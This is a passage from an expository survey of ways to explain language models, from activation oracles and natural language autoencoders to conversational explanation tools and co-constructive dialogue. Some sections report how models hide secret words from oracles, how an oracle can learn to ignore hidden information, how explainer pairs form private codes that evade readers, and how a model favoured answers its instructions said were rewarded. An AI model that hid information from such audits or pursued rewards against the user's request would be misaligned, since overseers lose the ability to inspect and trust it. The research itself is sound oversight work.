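The simplest version describes a single direction. Multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in a token's activation and adding the results gives the direction's strength at that token. Researchers often find directions with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns a large set of directions, a few of which can be added together to roughly rebuild any activation. Many of these directions, called features, respond to something recognisable, such as city names. The autoencoder learns only to rebuild activations from a few features, so descriptions of the features have to come from somewhere else.

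In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labeling of a model's internal states, starting with single neurons in GPT-2. A language model receives texts that strongly activate a neuron and proposes a description of it. A simulator model then uses only this description to predict how strongly the neuron activates at each token of a text. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The figures below are invented.

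| | the | year | 's | best | and | most | unpredictable | comedy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real strength | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | |
| Simulated from "praise" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Simulated from "superlatives" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |

"Superlatives" clearly scores best here. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* notes, citing Bills and colleagues themselves, that the score doesn't distinguish a description of what the neuron does from one of something that merely correlates with it. If this neuron actually responded to rankings of any kind, for example, "superlatives" would score well on film reviews and badly on football tables.

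### Training a model to explain itself

The descriptions that such methods produce can also serve as training data. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* fine-tunes explainers on three types of question, each with answers from an existing method:

- *Feature descriptions:* What kinds of input activate this direction? The answers are descriptions from the procedure above.
- *Activation patching:* What happens to the output if someone replaces part of the model's internal state? Researchers run the target on "Paris is the capital of", swap in activations from "Rome is the capital of", and record whether the answer changes and to what.
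- *Input ablation:* What happens if part of the input is missing? The target answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "The answer is B", and then answers it again without the hint.

The explainer learns to write the recorded answers, much as models trained on e-SNLI learned to write people's reasons. But the recorded answers are measurements of the target, so an explainer that learns them well has learned something about the target.

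The study tests the "privileged access hypothesis", that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. The explainers described features of Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. Each explainer received the direction in place of a word, and a learned conversion adapted it if the explainer's activations had a different format. The first score in the table is a language model's rating of how well descriptions of new features matched the reference descriptions. The second is the simulator's correlation for whole activations, which the explainers had not seen in training. Both scores have a maximum of 100.

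| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, conversion trained in advance | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, conversion starting from random numbers | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another company | 70.3 | 21.1 |
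| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The target explained itself better than a model almost nine times its size did, especially on whole activations. Closely related models did about as well as the target. When Gemma-2-9B was the target, its chat version did better than Gemma-2-9B itself, scoring 57.1 on new features against 43.5, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5. Across the Llama experiments, explainers generally did better the more their activations resembled the target's. The advantage therefore seems to come more from a shared activation format, which related models also have, than from self-knowledge.

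On the other two question types, each model predicted its own results better than the other model did. The figures are percentages of answers that correctly predicted both whether the output would change and what it would be.

| Target | Explainer | Activation patching | Input ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 63.8 |
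| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 41.7 | 56.7 |

The advantage switches sides with the target, so neither model can simply be the better explainer. Without training, Qwen3-8B scored only 5.0 and 8.9 on itself, and it rarely predicted that removing a hint would change its answer. But the patching result may have little to do with reading activations. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on the patching questions without giving it the swapped-in activation, it still scored 59.9. Most of its success must have come from the rest of the question and its ability to predict how a model like itself tends to answer.

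The training answers are also imperfect. The researchers examined 100 descriptions that the rating model scored at zero and attributed over 40% of the failures to bad reference descriptions. For example, one feature responded to phrases such as "rather than". Its reference description was "technical terms and phrases", while the trained explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts.

### Activation oracles

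An explainer trained on three types of question can answer only those. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to answer any question about another model's activations. In one example, the target model reads a film review, and the researchers save its layer 18 activations at three tokens. The oracle, which never sees the review, then receives a prompt with the layer number, three placeholder tokens and the question "Is this a positive sentiment?"

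The saved activations enter at the placeholders, after the oracle's second layer. If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v is the saved one, the oracle continues with

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Suppose h is (2, 0) and v is (30, 40), which has length 50. Shrinking v to length 2 gives (1.2, 1.6), so h′ is (3.2, 1.6). The oracle thus receives the direction of the saved activation but not its size.

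Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three tasks. In the first, the oracle answers questions about instructions the target received, such as to talk like a pirate. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, including questions about its sentiment. In the third, it predicts the words just before or after the saved activations. This third task can use any text, so it needs no labelled data.

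An oracle might do well on such tasks by reconstructing the text and answering from it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested whether it could find information that the text didn't contain. They used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another test, the target model had learned facts about fictional people and read only a person's name. Oracles for three openly available models correctly identified details such as the person's favourite food or sport about 14% of the time, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time.

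Oracles can evidently extract information that is not in the text, but their answers in these tests were usually wrong. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that oracles also tend to answer whether or not they have good grounds, because they were never trained to express doubt.

### Overconfidence, generic answers and blind spots

Asking an oracle how sure it is doesn't help determine whether its answer is right. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles on the secret-word task, with 20 possible words and 6,000 samples for each oracle and method. When asked for a confidence from 0 to 100, one oracle answered "100" almost every time. Another gave higher confidence scores, on average, when its answers were wrong.

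Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer came up gave a much better estimate of confidence than the oracle's own number. In one case, where the hidden word was "blue", the oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one, while the repeated answers gave 75% for the right one and 10% for the wrong one. Across the four oracles, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6 to 18 percentage points with repeated questions and 56 to 78 with the oracle's own number.

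Most wrong answers named none of the 20 words. The oracles instead wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", often echoing the question. Torrielli and colleagues cite similar findings by Jakkli and others, who tried oracles on safety tasks and judged about half of the free-text answers too generic to check. When Torrielli and colleagues had the oracles score each of the 20 words instead of writing freely, accuracy rose from 22% to 59% for one oracle and from 41% to 65% for another, so the information was often there even when the written answer was wrong. But scoring only works with a list of candidates, which someone looking for an unknown secret doesn't have.

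An oracle can also learn to overlook specific information. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained models to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and then trained a separate oracle on each model's activations. In the clearest set of results, an oracle trained on the original model, which had no word to hide, named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on models hiding a different word named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model hiding the same word named it 35% of the time. Bersia and Gaintseva had expected the "leaf" oracle to specialize in reading the "leaf" model.

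A simple classifier could still detect the word "leaf" in the oracle's activations, and undoing the oracle's training in its middle layers made it more likely to say the word. One plausible reason is that the oracle learned to ignore "leaf" because the word was present in the activations throughout training but was almost never part of a correct answer. If so, training an oracle on a suspicious model could hide the information the investigator is looking for.

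### Natural language autoencoders

Unlike an oracle, a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) doesn't need questions with known answers for training, or someone to think of the right question when it is used. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and published it in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Chalnev, an independent researcher, arrived at much the same idea.

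An NLA consists of two modified copies of the target system. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. It has only the layers up to the one that produced the original activation, plus a final conversion step.

Training aims to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. With h for the activation, z for the verbalizer's description and R(z) for what the reconstructor makes of it, the quantity to minimise is

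L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

over many activations and descriptions. The researchers report success as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), which compares this error with that of always guessing the mean activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two numbers are enough to show the calculation. Suppose a model has only the two activations below, whose mean is (0.5, 0.5).

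| Activation at | Original | Rebuilt from the text | Squared error | Squared distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "comedy" | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| "drama" | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Average | | | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The FVE is 1 − 0.14/0.50 = 0.72. A perfect reconstructor would score 1, and one that returned the mean for every text would score 0.

Training can't start from plain copies of the target, because a model that has never received an activation in place of a word writes nonsense about it. For a warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. The warm start usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

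The main training then uses no summaries. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the original activation from each description. The verbalizer affects the prediction error only through the words it outputs, so it learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. A penalty for departing too far from the verbalizer's earlier way of writing helps keep the text readable. The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

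Each of these NLAs reads a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and generates about 500 tokens per activation, so explaining every token of a long conversation is impractical. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, offers NLAs for two openly available models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) report that these NLAs can also name features from sparse autoencoders and that the names are sometimes sensible, though Lin and Chanin don't know why.

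Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied the method to the difference between a model's activations before and after it learned a secret word. The resulting text revealed the word for most of the models they tested.

### A rhyme and a language

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a couplet's first line, which ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's text already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

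To test whether the model's rhyme depended on this, the researchers edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited versions into two activations. The researchers scaled up the difference between them and added it to the model's own activation at the line break. When the addition was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on this model.

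A second experiment addresses the possibility that the added numbers only made the word "mouse" more likely, without changing any plan. The user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and adding the difference made odd numbers much more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the text had captured a belief the model held before it chose a number.

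*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers a weaker reading. The added numbers carry the content of the edit, so the model may react much as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers incur a penalty. That would show the state affects the choice, but the state could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs. The result is also fragile, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. The model's behaviour changed with small details of the prompt and didn't seem to recur on the public version.

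The language-switching case is more convincing because the evidence came from outside the NLA. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case the model answered in Russian, and the verbalizer's text repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. These mentions began before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In four other conversations, the text also named the eventual language early and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

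This pattern in the verbalizer's text led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated some training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. They looked for such data and found it, so they could confirm the cause without relying on the text.

### Does text that allows reconstruction have to be true?

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the method, calls an explanation good "if it leads to an accurate reconstruction". But an accurate reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. L does not require the text to be accurate or even readable. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their FVE rose.

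Readable text can also identify an activation without describing it correctly. Suppose a language model has a state that only records the word "year", and this state occurs almost exclusively in reviews by enthusiastic critics. If the verbalizer always writes "The model has recognised an enthusiastic critic" for that state, the reconstructor can learn to rebuild the state perfectly, even though the sentence is wrong about what the model is doing. This distinction between identifying and describing is the central objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

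*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that explanations from Chalnev's version of the method picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good". Simple classifiers trained on the same activations were also better at sorting them into categories.

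The verbalizer's text sometimes contains false details. In the couplet experiment, it quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the input. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat even as reconstruction, measured by FVE, improved.

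*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) examines why the score fails to penalize some false details. Suppose the verbalizer describes the comedy fragment as "an enthusiastic review of a French comedy". If changing "French" to "Italian" leaves the rebuilt activation the same, both descriptions get the same score, so the verbalizer isn't penalized for inventing the nationality. Dingeto made such changes to 1,517 specific claims by a publicly available NLA for the model Qwen-2.5-7B. The NLA's reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the claims noticeably affected them.

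The 2% is a lower bound, since the test often missed information known to be in the activation. But other results also suggest that the verbalizer was adding details that the activation did not hold. Paraphrasing the descriptions hardly affected the reconstruction, while blanking out the content words ruined it, so the score seems to depend on the gist. Simple classifiers also found much more gist than specific information in the activations themselves.

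Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial texts for which the correct description was known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on a false statement, as if "French" stood for "Italian". A separately trained reconstructor could make little use of the false statements but still benefited from the true ones.

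Fraser-Taliente and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism and state that their objective doesn't enforce accuracy. On private codes, they report that paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which suggests that the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. This is good evidence against codes hidden in word choice or order, but weaker evidence against codes like Dingeto's, because a false statement is still false after translation and can still be used as a signal.

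They also argue that the text becomes more informative with training. On five tests with known answers, such as whether the text reveals facts about the user that the context implies, performance improved as the FVE rose, though sometimes only a little (from 83% to 86% in one test). The verbalizer isn't asked a question, so they regard an unexpected theme in its text, such as "Russian", as stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes" to a question about Russian, which could be a guess prompted by the wording.

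Because the explanations can contain false details, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading them for themes. Claims about the general subject were true more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were true more often than those that appeared once. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too unreliable for checking any single claim. Anthropic has used NLAs to audit models before release. The researchers advise treating the text as a source of hypotheses to test by other means.

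All of this advice is based on claims about the input text, which anyone can check against that text. Readers have no comparable way to check claims about the model's internal states, such as "the model suspects that the critic is being ironic". The researchers acknowledge that their findings may not apply to such claims, which are the main reason for reading activations.

Dingeto proposes changing the target system instead of the explainer. During training, the target gets an extra task that keeps chosen information easy for a simple classifier to read from its activations. A separate classifier can then check the verbalizer's claims. In a small language model trained this way, the check ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. The method covers only information that the developers chose in advance, so it would not have helped with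 the unexpected Russian.

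## Delivering explanations in conversation

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question, and readers can't ask it one afterwards. Most of the explanations covered so far have the same limitation. Suppose a visitor to the film site reads "The label rests mostly on the word 'best'." This doesn't explain why a similar review got the opposite label, if that is what the visitor wanted to know, and a visitor who doesn't know that classifiers weigh words would need more background. The site could try to cover every case in one long text, but each visitor would then have to search it for the part they need.

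In their *Mediators* proposal, Feldhus and colleagues suggest keeping each explanation short and letting people ask for more until they are satisfied. They cite interviews by Lakkaraju and others in which decision-makers strongly preferred this kind of dialogue and wanted to question a model as they would "another colleague".

### The Mediator design

Feldhus and colleagues designed the Mediator as a go-between for sentiment classifiers and their users, but didn't build it. Each message from the explainee sets off five steps:

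1. *Understand the question.* The program works out what kind of explanation the person wants. People can word the same request in many ways, and some requests need a good grasp of grammar. To answer "What if the sentence was in passive voice?", the program first has to rewrite the sentence.
2. *Choose a method.* "Which words matter most?" calls for an attribution, and "What would flip the label?" calls for a counterfactual. There may be dozens of possible counterfactuals, so the program also has to pick one.
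3. *Run the method* on the target system.
4. *Word the answer.* The program turns the result into a sentence or two, aiming to fill the most gaps in the person's knowledge with the fewest statements.
5. *Track what the explainee knows.* The program updates its record of the conversation and of the person's knowledge, and uses both for the next answer.

The last step involves both the explainee's mental model of the classifier, meaning their beliefs about how it behaves, and the Mediator's model of what the explainee knows. Cawsey's EDGE system already kept a model of the user's knowledge and expertise in 1991. Feldhus and colleagues suggest checking the explainee's understanding by having them predict the classifier's output for a new text.

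They leave open how a Mediator can tell that an explanation is finished. They also propose training both the classifier and the explainer on people's objections, but warn that people's misconceptions could make the classifier worse. Misconceptions could also make the explainer worse. Suppose a Mediator correctly reports that a classifier relied on "year", and the visitor objects that nobody would judge a film by that word. An explainer trained on this objection would stop reporting a real fault.

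### Four kinds of follow-up question

The design distinguishes four kinds of follow-up. Suppose the visitor has asked which words mattered most in the comedy fragment, and the Mediator has named "best" and "unpredictable". The replies below use the invented figures from earlier sections.

The visitor asks what would happen without "best". This is an *input edit*. The Mediator deletes the word, runs the classifier again and replies that the label would still be positive, but with a probability of 0.58 instead of 0.91.

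Next, the visitor asks how the word would have to change to flip the label. This request is a *scope restriction* because it limits the search to one part of the text. The Mediator needs its record of the conversation to resolve "the word" to "best". It tries replacements and reports that "finest" would make the label negative.

The visitor finds this odd and asks which words counted towards "negative". This question is a *foil edit*, meaning that it asks about the other label. The Mediator replies that only "comedy" did, and only slightly, since deleting it would raise the probability of "positive" to 0.92.

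In the fourth kind, an *explanation source edit*, the explainee asks for a different explanation method. Feldhus and colleagues expect this from developers more than from laypeople. For example, the site's developer might ask for Shapley values instead of deletion scores.

The Mediator's record now shows that the visitor knows "best" isn't decisive by itself, but hasn't heard what happens when both words are removed. The Mediator could ask the visitor to predict the label in that case. If the visitor guesses "positive", the Mediator can explain that the probability would fall to 0.41, which flips the label.

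A Mediator could also offer a reason from a text generator, such as "Unpredictable comedies are funny," the proposal's example for this fragment. Feldhus and colleagues want people to have both faithful and plausible explanations available. But the two look alike in a chat, so unless each reply includes its source, the visitor can't tell which sentences report measurements of the classifier.

### InterroLang and its two user studies

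A year later, *InterroLang* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented an early working tool of this kind, a chat program originally built to explain models of tabular data and adapted for text classifiers. The tool explained one classifier that detected offensive tweets, one that answered yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and one that sorted lines of dialogue by function, such as asking or informing.

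InterroLang turns each question into a command. For example, "Which three words matter most in text 26?" becomes an instruction to select text 26, compute word scores and return the top three. One small model picks the operation, and another finds the details, such as the text's number. If a detail is missing, the program prompts the user for it. "This sample" is treated as the last text discussed. The program then runs the command and usually puts the result into a template.

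The program produced exactly the right command for 79% to 84% of the questions people typed during the user studies, depending on the classifier. GPT-Neo, a language model given 20 examples in its prompt, did so for 67% to 73%. Mistakes at this step are hard to notice because a wrong command can still return a correct measurement, but one that answers a question the user didn't ask.

In the first study, ten students who worked at the researchers' institute tried the tool and rated its replies. They found 69% of the summaries of a classifier's mistakes helpful, 63% of the free-text reasons, 42% of the word scores and 27% of the counterfactuals. The program that wrote the counterfactuals often failed to find a change that flipped the label. The students' average satisfaction with whole conversations was between 2.5 and 3.1 out of 5.

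The second study tested whether people could guess a classifier's output. Six people took part, including four of the paper's authors. Each received nine texts and saw explanations of the hidden output one at a time, in random order, until they felt ready to guess.

| Explanation seen | Correct guesses | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text reason | 95% | 68% |
| Word scores | 91% | 83% |
| Sentence scores | 90% | 60% |
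| Similar training examples | 88% | 62% |
| Counterfactual | 85% | 25% |
| Small edit that causes an error | 84% | 56% |

Participants typically needed about four turns before guessing. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that conversations help people predict a classifier's output more reliably than single explanations do. The study is weak evidence for this because everyone could continue to the next explanation, and no comparison group had to guess after only one. Participants could also read the text, which often makes the label obvious.

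The success of the free-text reasons is especially doubtful. A separate language model wrote them from the text and the classifier's label, so they were not based on any measurement of how the classifier worked. That model also had access to the answer that participants had to guess.

### One model for every job

InterroLang used separate models to understand questions, classify texts and write reasons. *LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) uses a single language model to interpret the user's request, perform the task, explain the output and reply. Ordinary programs still compute word scores from the model's gradients and fill in templates.

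The model interprets a request by first choosing an operation from the full list and then filling in the details. On 119 test questions, a 70-billion-parameter model produced the right command 88% of the time with this method, compared with 67% with an older method that showed it only examples similar to the question. Two seven-billion-parameter models reached 82% and 85% with the new method.

Using one model makes LLMCheckup much easier to build and adapt to new tasks. Users can enter their own texts and choose whether each method is explained for beginners or experts. Wang and colleagues consider self-explanation crucial for faithfulness. The target system has access to its own activations, but the models that described their own computations well had special training for it, and LLMCheckup uses models without additional training.

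The main risk is that one weakness can affect several tasks. If a language model treats "unpredictable" as praise in the review of the car with unpredictable brakes, it may repeat the misreading when the developer asks it to explain the label, and it may leave the word in place when asked for a negative version of the review. A separate explainer could also make mistakes, but they would be less likely to match the target's, and a disagreement between the two would give the developer something to investigate.

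In one test, Wang and colleagues had models paraphrase common-sense questions in ways that should not change the answer. The answer changed half the time with the two smaller models and never with the 70-billion-parameter model. When it changed, either the paraphrase had altered the question or the model had answered the same question differently, and a user can't easily tell which when the same model paraphrases and answers. Wang and colleagues left user studies to later work, so they have no evidence on whether LLMCheckup helps people.

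Feldhus (2024), who co-authored both tools, criticised the conversational systems of the time, including these two, for resembling question answering. People request an explanation and receive one, but the systems take too little account of context and the person asking. The tools had largely implemented the first four steps of the Mediator design but neglected the fifth.

### What people read into an explanation

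More recent tools use a language model to choose an operation but leave the computing to a program. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, September 2026) describes one such system. Its language model interprets the question and picks a method from a fixed list. Ordinary code then runs the method, so the language model doesn't make up the values. The language model still writes the reply, however, and can introduce the same kinds of errors that occur when other scores are put into words.

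The model being explained was a small neural network, not an NLP system. It used six facts about a person's finances to score their application for a higher credit card limit. But the study is about how people misread explanations, and they probably misread word scores in similar ways.

Xuan and colleagues first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning. Each saw three explanations of one applicant's score:

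- a chart of SHAP values
- a counterfactual giving the smallest changes that would lead to a better score
- curves showing how the score would change if one fact varied and the others stayed the same

For each explanation, the participants answered four questions, such as which facts mattered most and what the applicant should change. No single explanation contained the answers to all four. Participants mostly understood what an explanation showed but rarely noticed when it didn't contain the answer. Seven of the nine assumed that the facts in the counterfactual were the most important. All nine judged importance by the shape of the curves. Four thought a negative SHAP value showed which way the applicant should change that fact.

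Xuan and colleagues call such explanations *leaky*, because reading them correctly depends on details they don't show. Showing all three explanations together didn't reliably correct the mistakes. People tended to stick with a favourite and treat the others as confirmation. A simple chatbot that answered each question with the right explanation often failed too, since it never mentioned that the person had misread the previous one.

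The Explanation Navigator therefore checks each question against notes on what the current explanation can and can't show. If that explanation can't answer the question, the program displays the reason and offers one that can. On the film site, a visitor who sees a score of 0.33 for "best" might ask whether writing "best" twice would make the review even more positive. The program would display a message that the score only compares the fragment with and without the word, then run the classifier on the new text.

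Xuan and colleagues tested this on 316 people, who saw either SHAP charts or curves. One group received only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. A second group could also chat with a version of the chatbot that pointed out misreadings but didn't offer another explanation. A third group used the full chatbot. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot's help. For six of these questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

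| Correct answers | Explanation only | Misreadings pointed out | Full program |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP chart, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The guidance clearly helped. The people who chatted did better on the answerable questions, where they should have done worse if they had simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. Time may account for part of the gain, because the chat groups spent about 16 minutes on the study and the first group only 10. But it can't explain why the full program worked better than the partial one, since those two groups took almost equally long.

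Even with the full program, people got more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrong. They also had to ask the program at least five questions about each of two practice applicants, which visitors to a website might not do.

### Whether free conversation beats set questions

In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), people had to fit as many valuable activities as possible into a family's afternoon with help from an AI planner, a program that works out sequences of actions. They could ask why some activities clashed. As in the Explanation Navigator, language models translated the questions and answers, while other software found the conflicts.

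Of the 131 participants, 66 could type questions freely or pick from suggestions, and 65 chose from set questions with template answers. The first group rated the explanations as more helpful, but the two groups' plans were about equally good, with average scores of 20.8 and 20.5 out of 27. In the first group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher. This may be because the conversations helped, or because keener participants both asked more and planned better.

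People also needed help deciding what to ask. In a pilot study, laypeople struggled to think of questions, and in the main study 62% of the first group's questions came from the suggestions. Half of the conversations ended after one question and one answer, so a single answer was often but not always enough. Fouilhé and colleagues tested only one planning problem, and the results may differ for explanations of a text classifier.

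### Building an explanation together

In all of these tools, the person asks and the program answers. Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2020) argue in *Explanation as a Social Practice* that in everyday explanations, the explainer and explainee instead *co-construct* the explanation, building it together as they talk. Even the explanandum, the thing to be explained, is a "moving target", since people often discover what they don't understand only during the conversation.

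The explainer does this through monitoring and scaffolding. Monitoring means watching for signs of what the explainee has understood. Scaffolding means giving temporary help that is just beyond what the explainee could manage alone. Rohlfing and colleagues describe the process with three quantities that can change at every moment t:

- C_EE[t] is the explainee's actual understanding, which the explainer can't observe.
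- M_ER(C_EE[t]) is the explainer's estimate of that understanding.
- G_ER[t] is what the explainer wants the explainee to understand.

The explainer chooses what to do next based on the difference between the goal and the estimate:

Δ(G_ER[t], M_ER(C_EE[t]))

Suppose a colleague of the developer wants the visitor to understand that "best" counted most in this fragment. The visitor replies, "So every review with 'best' in it is positive." The colleague infers that the visitor has understood the main point but drawn a false conclusion from it. To correct this, the colleague shows the visitor a review that contains "best" and has a negative label. The visitor then asks why the site labels reviews at all, which changes the goal of the explanation.

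Dominik and Drechsler's formal pattern also includes the explainee's beliefs, but it treats them as known before the explanation starts. In Rohlfing and colleagues' account, the explainer can only estimate these beliefs, and the estimate may be wrong and soon goes out of date. They leave open how a program could make this estimate or calculate the difference, so they offer a framework for research rather than a method.

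Studies of human conversation support the emphasis on monitoring. Rohlfing and colleagues cite an experiment by Clark and Krych in which pairs who couldn't monitor each other made eight times as many errors as those who could. But the pairs weren't explaining anything to each other, and Rohlfing and colleagues note that research on explanatory conversations is still needed.

*Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand* (Wachsmuth and Alshomary, 2022) provides transcripts of 65 English dialogues from a *Wired* video series in which people explain each of 13 topics to five explainees with different levels of knowledge. Five professionals labelled each of the 1,550 turns by its topic, its type (such as a question) and its role in the explanation. The dialogues average about 24 turns, far more than most conversations with the planner. They were made for an audience, though,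 so they may be longer and tidier than everyday explanations.

### Language models as partners in an explanation

A language model can follow instructions to behave more like these human explainers, but this doesn't necessarily help people learn. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) analysed conversations between 277 people and Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter model from 2024. The topics were the board game Quarto, the sleep cycle and black holes, so the model was explaining general knowledge rather than its own behaviour. In one condition, the model was instructed only to explain. In the other, it was also instructed to monitor and scaffold, and was given definitions of both terms.

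With the longer instructions, the model tested people's prior knowledge more often and gave shorter replies. People sent more messages and rated the model as more co-constructive, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.7. But they answered 74.6% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 75.1% in the other condition. The longer instructions led to more very good scores and more poor ones, so the averages may hide an effect.

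The model was better at asking people what they knew than at adapting to their answers. Fichtel and colleagues examined 14 conversations in which someone signalled that they didn't understand. On a standard measure of reading difficulty, the model's next explanations were about 15% simpler for sleep and black holes, but 38% harder for Quarto. People who did more of the explaining tended to understand the topic better, though the correlation was weak. Fichtel and colleagues think some of the poor scores may be because the model didn't consistently encourage people to do this.

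### The whole exchange as the explanation

Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, argue that researchers should study the whole exchange, including its timing, tone and misunderstandings, as the unit of explanation. They object that much work on conversational explanation treats the conversation only as a way to deliver explanations. Their position paper supports its argument with invented scenarios and earlier research rather than a new experiment.

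In one scenario, a student named Kimi keeps making the same algebra mistake, and an AI tutor gives her the same correct explanation three times. Someone rating the explanation alone would find nothing wrong with it. Only the full conversation shows that the tutor should have noticed the explanation wasn't working and tried another, as a human tutor would have.

This is a good reason to test what people believe at the end of a conversation, as Xuan and colleagues did, and not just how they rate each reply. Individual sentences still need checking, because a conversation can make an unfaithful explanation more convincing. In another of Mathur and Desai's scenarios, David tells a travel assistant that he has a child and likes the outdoors. The assistant recommends a destination and says it prioritised family-friendly parks because of what he had said. David is satisfied, but he can't tell whether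 his remarks affected the recommendation or were only used to write the explanation. To find out, someone would have to delete the remarks and see whether the assistant still recommends the same place.

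## Testing whether an explanation is true of the system

Deleting David's remarks would show whether they affected the travel assistant's recommendation, but not how. The mention of a child may have moved some parks up the list, or the assistant may have responded only to his liking for the outdoors. A language model keeps no readable record of its reasons, so researchers compare its explanation with something they can observe, usually what the system does after they change its input, its reasoning text or its parameters. Inferring the system's reasons from that observation always requires an assumption.

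### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg identified, but did not endorse, three assumptions in the tests researchers were using by 2020. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that none of the three holds for language models.

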